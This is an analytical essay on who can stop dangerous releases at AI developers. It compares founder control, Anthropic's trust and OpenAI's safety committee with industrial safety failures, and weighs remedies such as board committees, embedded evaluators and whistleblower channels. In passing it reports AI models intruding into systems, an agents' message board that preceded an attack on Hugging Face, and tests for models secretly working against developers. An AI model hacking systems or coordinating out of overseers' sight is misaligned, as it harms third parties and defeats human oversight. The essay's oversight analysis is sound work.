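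Any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote the special share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, needs the support of three others. Co-founders who thought he was taking too much risk could in principle vote against him, but they have rarely seemed likely to. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* described the founders as a group that left OpenAI together in 2020 and has stayed united since, and one of them is Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president.

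The founders vote on only part of the board, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) holds a different special share that lets it elect four of the seven directors. According to Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, the trust's appointees became a majority only in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined.

The trust nominates the director for the fourth of those seats, but appointing or removing that director also requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. HeadTopics compiles its stories from other outlets with the help of AI, so it is a weak source by itself. But the blogger thezvi, who went through the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also described one of the trust's seats as "trickier" than the rest. Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee, and HeadTopics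 expected the founders to control it. If so, the trust and the founders each choose three directors and have to agree on the one who would break a tie.

Even a firm majority would give the trust only indirect power over a model. The trustees can't order a director to vote a certain way. To stop a release, they would have to persuade their appointees or replace them, and the new directors would then have to overrule the chief executive, possibly within days. It is also unclear whether the question would reach the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that he had not seen any explicit rule that the final decision on releasing a dangerous model goes to the board.

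The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose new members themselves, in consultation with the company. When Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined, Anthropic listed three other trustees, from global health, national security and law. thezvi called the group a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Frazier described relying on so few people as a gamble on their character, and noted that the founders had helped choose the first trustees.

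The founders' special share will lapse once most of them have left, which could take decades, and the trust will then have the most power on the board. For now, the founders might also be able to overrule the trust by voting together with employees, according to thezvi's reading of the prospectus.

### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

OpenAI's founders have no comparable block of votes. The OpenAI Foundation chooses every director, although it owns only 26% of the company. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt the release of even those models that meet the company's own safety thresholds, Stokel-Walker reported. This matters because thresholds can leave out a danger that nobody foresaw.

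At OpenAI, a group of staff assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can step in after that decision.

The strength of the SSC's power depends on what happens if it says nothing. If OpenAI needs the SSC's consent, a model the SSC has heard too little about stays unreleased, but if the SSC has only a veto, the model is released unless someone tells the SSC in time that there is a reason to object. *Not For Private Gain* describes the power as an approval right, but the contract is not public. OpenAI's published procedure for judging releases, dated April 2025, does not mention the SSC's power to halt them. Outsiders also don't know whether the SSC could stop an internal test that involves no release, like the one that led to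 the Hugging Face attack.

If the SSC and the company's managers disagreed badly enough, the Foundation could replace the company's directors. But because the two boards overlap heavily, most of the Foundation's directors would be voting on whether to remove themselves. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general required a second director, in addition to SSC chair Zico Kolter, to serve only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 seems to have met that condition about a month before the deadline.

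Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain. Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies nonprofits, thinks the agreements protect the mission better than earlier proposals did. She also told Stokel-Walker that, for directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

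### Meta, Google and xAI

Three other large developers have simpler arrangements. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, owned about 13% of the company in 2025 but held about 61% of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held just over half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet. Neither is chief executive, so they could in principle support the board against management. xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024 and is now part of SpaceX. According to The Straits Times, a share sale in 2026 left power at SpaceX concentrated with Elon Musk.

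| Developer | Who chooses the directors | Who could overrule the chief executive on a release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The LTBT chooses three and nominates a fourth; the founders' votes decide the other three | The board, by majority vote |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The SSC, or the company's board |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | The board, but he could replace its members |
| Google | Page and Brin, if they agree | Alphabet's board, if they support it |
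| xAI | Musk | SpaceX's board, but he could replace its members |

Founder control at Meta has also weakened shareholder proposals as a source of warnings. Directors find it hard to dismiss a proposal that has wide support at an annual meeting. Activists used proposals for years to raise concerns about children's safety on Meta's platforms, and the company resisted them. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns, The Straits Times reported. Zuckerberg's votes meant that the activists could not win even if nearly every other shareholder agreed with them. They could still put the subject in front of the directors, so the failure was mainly that the company did not act on the warnings it received.

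### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board tested its formal power on November 17, 2023, when it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal right to do this, since its directors controlled the company through the nonprofit and had no duty to increase investors' profits.

Four days later, Altman was set to return. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had pressed for his return along with venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Gioino (2026) wrote in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Most of the directors who had voted to remove Altman left the board.

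Altman's founder control at OpenAI came from influence alone. The staff and investors who supported him could not outvote the directors, but they could leave or withhold money. That was enough to prevail, because the board would have had no working company to control without them. Many of the staff also owned equity in the business, which was worth more than $80 billion, so they stood to lose a great deal if it collapsed.

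A later review by the law firm WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products, had led to Altman's dismissal. Gioino wrote that the dismissal was reportedly due in part to safety concerns. The two accounts overlap, because some of the accusations against Altman were about what he had told the board on safety procedures. But the new board commissioned the review and published only a summary, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers separated the breakdown in trust from safety concerns.

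Given the review, the episode is poor evidence of what would happen if a board stopped an AI project because of a specific danger. The directors told staff very little about their reasons. If they had had an alarming test result to point to, some employees might have supported them, and investors might have found it harder to demand a return to normal. The episode is much better evidence about dismissals. If a board relies on the threat of removing a popular chief executive, staff and investors may not let it carry out that threat.

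TIME reported that during the OpenAI crisis, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at his company. Anthropic's rules differ from OpenAI's, but its employees can resign just as easily. The rules may even make a revolt simpler. If thezvi is right that founders and employees can together overrule the LTBT, they could get their way by voting, without threatening to leave as OpenAI's staff did.

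### Two delays and no resistance

The SSC has had more success with smaller demands. Kolter testified that nobody pushed back when the committee used its authority, such as when it formally requested two delays. Its many requests for more information also delayed models.

Kolter's sworn testimony is the best public evidence that a safety committee at an AI developer can change what the company does, because it describes completed decisions rather than formal powers. It also suggests that the committee influences releases mainly by asking questions, which is less confrontational than a veto.

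The absence of resistance is harder to interpret. Managers may accept the committee's authority, or the committee may have asked only for things they were willing to give. A week's delay to a minor model would matter little to managers, and Kolter did not say how long the delays lasted or which models they affected. The number of releases the committee reviewed is not public either. Two delays would suggest a demanding committee if it reviewed ten releases, but a fairly relaxed one if it reviewed a hundred. To learn whether the SSC can overrule managers, outsiders would need to know of a case in which managers strongly opposed its decision.

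### Whether guardians defeat their own purpose

The difference between a short delay and a dismissal is central to a dispute about bodies like the LTBT and the SSC. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School call members of these bodies "mission guardians" because the members can override investors to protect a company's mission. In their 2026 paper *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, which Gioino reported on for Fortune, they argue that guardians can harm the mission as well as investors.

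Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to independent directors who would choose their own successors and could override Unilever on the brand's social mission. In 2021, these directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that the company would not renew its Israeli partner's license. Seven American states sold nearly $1 billion of Unilever investments. In 2022, Unilever overrode the directors and gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

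Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors who did not trust Altman removed him, but within months he had returned, and those directors and several leading safety researchers had left. Fried told Gioino that the attempt to increase safety seemed to have reduced it overall.

The Ben & Jerry's directors clearly caused trouble for Unilever, but they probably didn't cause all of the fall in its share price. Gioino reported that the shares fell 8% in the first week and more than a fifth over six months. Unilever also warned about rising costs in that first week, and the six months ended with its unpopular bid for part of the drug company GlaxoSmithKline.

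The harm to the mission is better documented at Ben & Jerry's than at OpenAI. At Ben & Jerry's, the Israeli partner ended up with stronger rights than before. Nobody knows how safe OpenAI would be if its board had not removed Altman in 2023. The safety researchers might have left anyway, and the directors might have lost their influence more quietly. Fried and Reiter also have only three companies to study, and the guardians of the third, Anthropic, have not yet faced a serious conflict.

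They regard Anthropic's structure as the better one because a large enough majority of investors can end the trust and remove its directors. Fried said this makes the arrangement workable, since trustees who know they can lose their positions will back off before a conflict gets out of hand. That is a sensible way to settle a dispute over a product launch or an ice cream license. It is much less reassuring if the trustees are trying to stop something that could kill many people, because the most important warnings may also be the ones that cost investors most, and a trust that gives way whenever investors object strongly would fail to act on them.

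Fried could reply that a trust that refuses to give way will lose too, as OpenAI's directors did, and will have less influence afterwards. Both points seem right. Guardians can probably get delays, tests and extra safeguards, but they need outside help, such as from a regulator or court, to impose anything most of the company would fight.

Fried and Reiter wrote before Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026, and the power to remove the guardians may have changed hands since. On thezvi's reading, the founders hold it together with employees, whose special votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. If so, the trust would be weakest in disagreements with the people who run the company, which it exists to settle.

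### When one person dominated

High-hazard companies have also had leaders whom nobody could overrule. Stockton Rush was the co-founder and chief executive of OceanGate, which took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. On June 18, 2023, its submersible Titan imploded on the way down, killing Rush and four others. In an August 2025 report, the US Coast Guard blamed inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection, and a toxic workplace culture.

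Rush had heard warnings directly. In January 2018, David Lochridge, the director of marine operations, wrote an inspection report that listed safety problems and raised doubts about the carbon fiber hull. OceanGate fired him within days. It later replaced that hull, but after a dive in July 2022 people heard a loud bang from the new one, and sensors recorded a change in how it behaved under pressure. OceanGate did not investigate properly and kept diving. The Coast Guard found that the company used firings and threats of firing to discourage staff from raising concerns.

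Lochridge's written warning failed because Rush had already made up his mind, and no one else at the company could make him change it. This happened even though Rush understood the technology and shared the risk, which ought to make a founder more careful. He had a degree in aerospace engineering, piloted the submersible himself and died in it. The company also had few layers of management that could have weakened the warning.

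A leader can dominate a company without having founded it or owning many of its shares, as Don Blankenship, the chairman and chief executive, did at Massey Energy. On April 5, 2010, an explosion at the company's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Blankenship had told managers in a 2005 memo to ignore instructions to do anything other than "run coal". Evidence at his trial showed that he received production figures from the mine every half hour.

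The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration reported in 2011 that the mine kept two sets of books. Staff wrote down hazards in internal production records but left them out of the books inspectors read. Managers also intimidated miners to keep them from talking to inspectors. In 2015, a jury convicted Blankenship of conspiring to break mine safety rules, a misdemeanor, and acquitted him of more serious charges.

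Massey's directors could have known that something was wrong without those internal records. Inspectors had issued 515 public citations and orders at the mine in 2009 alone. Two directors had resigned in 2007, criticizing the company's confrontational approach to regulators. The board could have acted on this evidence, but it left Blankenship in charge.

BP had no controlling founder and its shares were widely held, yet its directors did not know how dangerous Texas City had become. A board can therefore be uninformed even when no founder controls the company. At OceanGate and Massey, the larger problem was that the person in charge knew about the danger and did not act on it.

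### Whether an expert founder helps

Founders of AI developers could do better than Rush because many of them are researchers who can interpret a strange test result themselves. Dario Amodei ran research at OpenAI, so he would probably understand an agents' message board faster than a director who runs a drug company. But even with seven founders who had long experience in AI, Anthropic took about three months to notice its models' intrusions.

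Founders who control the votes can also disappoint investors without being removed. Anthropic warns shareholders that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission, according to NDTV Profit, and shareholders cannot vote the founders out if it does. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which should make the share price matter less to them. A chief executive who could lose his job over one bad quarter might find it harder to hold back a model.

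Founder control protects the company from impatient shareholders but not from suppliers, customers, rivals or staff who want to sell their shares. The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Its cash at the end of September would cover nearly two years of payments at that rate, so it could afford to hold back a model for several months. It could not meet the whole commitment without much higher revenue, which depends on releasing better models.

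The founders' own beliefs may create pressure too. thezvi reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to speed up its own research. A founder who believes the world is safer with his company in the lead has a reason other than profit to keep going, and directors may find that reason harder to argue with than greed. HeadTopics reported a similar concern from Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, that people immersed in Silicon Valley's echo chambers might not ask the right questions about public benefit.

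Control also affects whether staff speak up. Suppose an employee values stopping a dangerous project at 100 and expects going to the board to harm her career by 10 on the same scale. Reporting is worthwhile if she thinks the board has more than a 10% chance of stopping the project. She might put that chance at 30% if the board can overrule the founders and 5% if it cannot. In the second case she says nothing, so a board that lacks the power to act also hears less from staff.

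An employee with a concern about a project could take it to a founder instead of the board. If she trusts him to listen, founder control may make her more likely to speak, because he can stop the project immediately without asking anyone. If she has seen him fire a colleague for a similar warning, she has no good alternative, since the board cannot protect her either. Founder control makes going to the board less useful, and how much this matters depends on whether staff can safely tell the founder he is wrong.

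## Industrial remedies now adopted for AI developers

Staff who cannot safely tell a founder he is wrong need another way to raise concerns. High-hazard companies have mainly relied on four remedies: a board safety committee, an internal team that checks safeguards, an outside auditor and a protected channel for staff to report problems. The largest American AI developers promised the first three in September 2026, when California law already required the fourth.

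### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name Trump prefers for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, listed its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release. They should also keep models from hacking into systems.
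2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The last layer comes close to an independent reporting channel, since auditors and internal checkers would report to directors. But the Accord is about a page long and does not appear to specify whether managers may edit the reports before directors see them.

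The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. On legislation, the signatories agreed only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Joe Biden's administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from similar companies in 2023.

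The White House announced deadlines on December 3, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. An auditor could therefore start work a month before there are standards to audit against. The commitment on directors is weaker, because the companies only "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the end of January.

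### A board safety committee

A safety committee gives managers a fixed occasion to report warnings and gives a few directors time to consider those that a full board would rush through. BP had such a committee before both of its worst recent accidents, and it received the yearly process-safety reports. After the Texas City explosion, BP put "safety" at the front of the committee's name. The board also appointed L. Duane Wilson, a former Baker Panel member, to report to the board on progress at the company's American refineries.

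Wilson gave BP's directors an independent source of information, but only about refineries, and the next disaster was on the Deepwater Horizon rig. No committee could have intervened on the night of the blowout, because the last signs of trouble appeared within hours of it. But the directors could have asked years earlier whether anyone was checking well control as carefully as Wilson was checking refineries.

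Boeing's board created its Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, but nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and had not put back the four bolts that held it in place. They also didn't record the removal, so there was no warning about that aircraft for anyone to report to the board.

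However, the investigators found that Boeing had struggled for at least ten years with how its staff documented the removal of parts, and that its fixes had not worked. A committee that asked for a list of old, unsolved problems might have found this one.

These two cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because companies often create safety committees when they are already in trouble. Suppose that 20 of 100 companies each have a 10% chance of a serious accident per year, and the other 80 each have a 1% chance. If only the 20 riskier companies create committees, and the committees halve their risk, those companies will still have accidents at five times the rate of the rest. A simple comparison would then make the committees look harmful, even though they reduced the risk. Comparing each company before and after can make committees look more effective than they are, since accidents tend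 to become less frequent after an unusually bad year anyway.

No well-known study compares rates of major accidents at companies with and without a board safety committee. The closest research is about pollution, and its findings conflict. *Is Environmental Governance Substantive or Symbolic?* (Rodrigue, Magnan and Cho, 2013) found that in American companies in polluting industries, arrangements such as board environmental committees served mostly to manage appearances. *The Role of Board Environmental Committees in Corporate Environmental Performance* (Dixon-Fowler, Ellstrand and Johnson, 2017) found that large companies with such committees had better environmental performance.

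The European Union has the most detailed guidance on what AI developers' directors should oversee. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. One way to satisfy its governance measures is to make a specific board committee, or another independent body, responsible for overseeing severe risks. Under the code, developers should also give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money and information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

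California's requirement is looser. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's "internal governance practices", but the law does not require a board committee.

BP had a safety committee before Deepwater Horizon, and OpenAI had its SSC well before the Hugging Face attack, so having a committee was not enough to prevent either event. An AI safety committee also needs figures that give early warning, staff who can check them, and authority over internal tests as well as releases. The public commitments are clearer about the committee's existence than about these requirements.

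### An internal assurance team

An internal assurance team checks whether safeguards work instead of taking the word of the people who run them. It can correct a junior employee's first judgement and notice when a reassuring metric leaves out the danger.

In 2004, before the Texas City explosion, BP's internal auditors reviewed the safety audits of 35 of the company's business units, including Texas City, and reported widespread tolerance of people breaking basic safety rules. The auditors' warning was clear, but managers did too little about it.

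After Deepwater Horizon, BP created a safety and operational risk division. Its staff worked inside the operating businesses and could intervene in the work. BP recorded 74 of the most serious process-safety events (Tier 1) in 2011 and 20 in 2013. Part of that fall probably came from selling assets, including the Texas City refinery, but the direction is encouraging. The division's main weakness as a source of information for directors was that it reported to the chief executive, so it helped the board only if he passed on its findings.

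The EU code addresses part of this problem by suggesting that an executive who monitors severe risks should not also run research or product development. It also suggests that someone else, such as the head of internal audit, give the board assurance that the whole system is adequate. Judging by SaferAI's ratings, most developers had promised nothing similar by the end of 2025.

An AI assurance team would need to be able to enter every restricted project and search old test records without waiting for an alert. A permanent team with that access might have found the intrusions by Anthropic's models months earlier. The Accord's internal team could do this work, but if it reports to the head of research, it will have the same trouble delivering bad news as everyone else who reports to that person.

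### An external auditor

Outside auditors should be more willing to report what a company's managers would prefer to leave out, because they do not rely on those managers for promotion, but they still need someone to hire them. On January 25, 2019, a dam holding mining waste collapsed in Brumadinho, Brazil, and killed 270 people. The German inspection company TÜV SÜD had certified it as stable a few months earlier. Brazilian prosecutors alleged that the mine's owner, Vale, had pressured the inspectors and had replaced another firm that would not certify the dam. Both companies denied wrongdoing.

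A company that can choose its auditor can keep looking until one approves, even if all the auditors are honest and competent. If each auditor has an 80% chance of rejecting a dangerous dam, the dam has a 20% chance of passing with one auditor, but a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of passing with at least one of three.

American nuclear operators avoid this because they have no choice. After the Three Mile Island accident, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other plants, inspect each plant about every two years, grade it and give the results to the operator's chief executive. The chief executives also learn at a yearly meeting how the others' plants did, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premium. INPO does not publish the grades.

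This arrangement relies on embarrassing a chief executive in front of his peers, which can work even if he ignores his own staff but fails if he doesn't mind being embarrassed. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes such a failure. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect, and in 1987 the regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators slept on duty. INPO had more effect when it then took its criticism to the company's board, and the chief executive soon left.

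No American reactor has melted down since INPO began its work, though stricter regulation is part of the reason. INPO's reviews have also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid. TEPCO belonged to INPO's international counterpart, but its Fukushima plant still flooded.

AI developers would find this model hard to copy because they compete with each other. Nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in separate regions, so they had few reasons to hide their mistakes from each other. They also had good reason to share them, because they knew that an accident at one plant could close all the others. The signatories of the Accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but Crowell & Moring warned that this could raise antitrust concerns and noted that plaintiffs had already sued over alleged coordination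 to slow AI development.

State law may make outside audits compulsory instead. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and Illinois's SB 315 requires annual safety audits. A yearly audit suits slow problems, such as fixes that stay overdue, but is less likely to catch a fast one in time. About 46 days passed between the first sighting of the agents' message board at OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face, so an annual audit on a random date would have had about a 13% chance (46 ÷ 365) of falling in that period.

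### What the embedded evaluators can see

Evaluators who work inside a company all year would avoid that problem. In September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to embed some at Anthropic, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access".

Anthropic announced its first partner, Accenture, within a week. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. It also acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should be independent and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. A joint investment is slightly at odds with that position, although the sum is small for a firm of Accenture's size.

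METR has more access than Anthropic's other evaluators. Six of its employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model designs. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can remove narrowly defined details, and METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing the detail. SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

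METR had already been studying Anthropic under a separate arrangement, and the results came out on November 5. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR thought Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates" how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

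A board needs to hear this kind of disagreement between a company and a reviewer who has seen the same private evidence. The public could not check who was right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. That may be a good reason to withhold them from the public, but directors should still see them.

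OpenAI announced its own program on November 16, with four groups. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* described their tasks:

- Apollo Research is testing whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR is assessing alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.
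- Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire is analyzing models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

These tasks are useful, but they give the evaluators less freedom than an employee has. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months under defined rules of access. Apollo kept the right to explain the limits of its work publicly. One limit is that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, added that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages.

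OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners and noted that OpenAI hired them voluntarily, but concluded that the program does not meet Altman's pledge. On the published terms, that seems right, because an evaluator who must involve the company before hearing an unexpected warning is a poor independent channel for it.

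Both companies have given more detail on what evaluators may publish than on whether evaluators can take a finding to the board. Publishing takes time and can lead to redactions. A private meeting with the SSC or Anthropic's trustees would be faster and need not reveal secrets to competitors.

### A protected reporting line

A protected reporting line is for people who recognize a danger but fear the consequences of reporting it. The best-known example is from aviation. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about when to descend. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it.

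In 1976, the American aviation regulator and NASA set up a confidential system for reporting near misses. NASA runs it, so reports do not go to the body that can punish pilots, and staff remove names before sharing what they learn. The regulator generally does not penalize someone who promptly reports an accidental violation. The system has collected reports of a very large number of near misses that airlines might not otherwise have heard about. It shares them across the industry but does not ensure that any airline's board reads them.

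Company-run reporting systems have a weaker record. An expert panel that reviewed Boeing for the regulator reported in February 2024 that managers and other staff saw the company's safety culture differently. Employees it interviewed questioned whether Boeing's reporting systems ensured open communication and protection from retaliation. Boeing's board had created its safety committee more than four years earlier.

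SB 53 requires large AI developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel whose reports reach the board. Under the text published by FindLaw, certain employees must be able to use it if they believe in good faith that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The developer must update the employee every month on its investigation, and at least once a quarter it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the developer may withhold it from that person but must still share it with the others, so a report that accuses the chief executive should reach the rest of the board.

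This is the strongest legal requirement among the four remedies because it names directors and sets a deadline, but the deadline is long for AI. If an OpenAI employee had reported the agents' message board when a team first saw it, and the company had shared reports only once a quarter, directors would have had about a 50% chance of hearing about it before the attack (46 ÷ 91). In practice the chance was much lower, because nobody had recognized a danger to report.

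The channel also leaves out many people who might notice a problem. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that only a select group of employees can use it to report catastrophic risks, though all employees can most likely use it to report violations of the law. This group is the staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who sees odd behavior in a restricted project might not belong to it, and a contractor such as Irregular would not. In a project with eight people, managers can often guess who wrote an anonymous report.

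The law also prohibits retaliation. An employee who sues has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons without the report. These rules protect the selected staff when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another member of the selected staff who can investigate or correct the problem. Embedded evaluators are not on this list, so an employee who reports a concern to Apollo may have less legal protection than one who reports it to her manager.

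Boise State Public Radio reported that OpenAI had fired three safety employees. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. The three later said they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. The station gave no reason for the dismissals, so they are not evidence of retaliation, but they could make other staff more careful about what they say to outsiders.

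The table sets out how far each remedy has come.

| Remedy | Filtering mechanism it targets | Industrial record | AI version | Missing part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board safety committee | Warnings that stop with senior managers or get too little of the board's time | BP had one before Deepwater Horizon and Boeing before the door-panel accident; no clear evidence on accident rates | The SSC, Anthropic's committee, the Accord and the EU code | Dedicated staff, early-warning figures and clear authority over internal tests |
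| Internal assurance team | Mistaken first judgements and measures that miss the danger | BP's auditors gave a warning in 2004 that managers did too little about; serious events fell after BP gave its checkers more power | The Accord's internal team and the EU code's separation of duties | A direct route to the board and access to every restricted project |
| External auditor | Managers' control over what the board hears | Inspectors certified the dam at Brumadinho; nuclear peer reviews did better but missed the damage at Davis-Besse | Embedded evaluators, the Accord and Illinois's annual audits | Auditors whom the company does not choose, free access to staff and a right to meet directors |
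| Protected reporting line | Fear of delivering bad news | Aviation's confidential system works well; Boeing's staff doubted theirs | SB 53's anonymous channel, with quarterly reports to directors | Faster delivery, and cover for all staff, contractors and conversations with evaluators |
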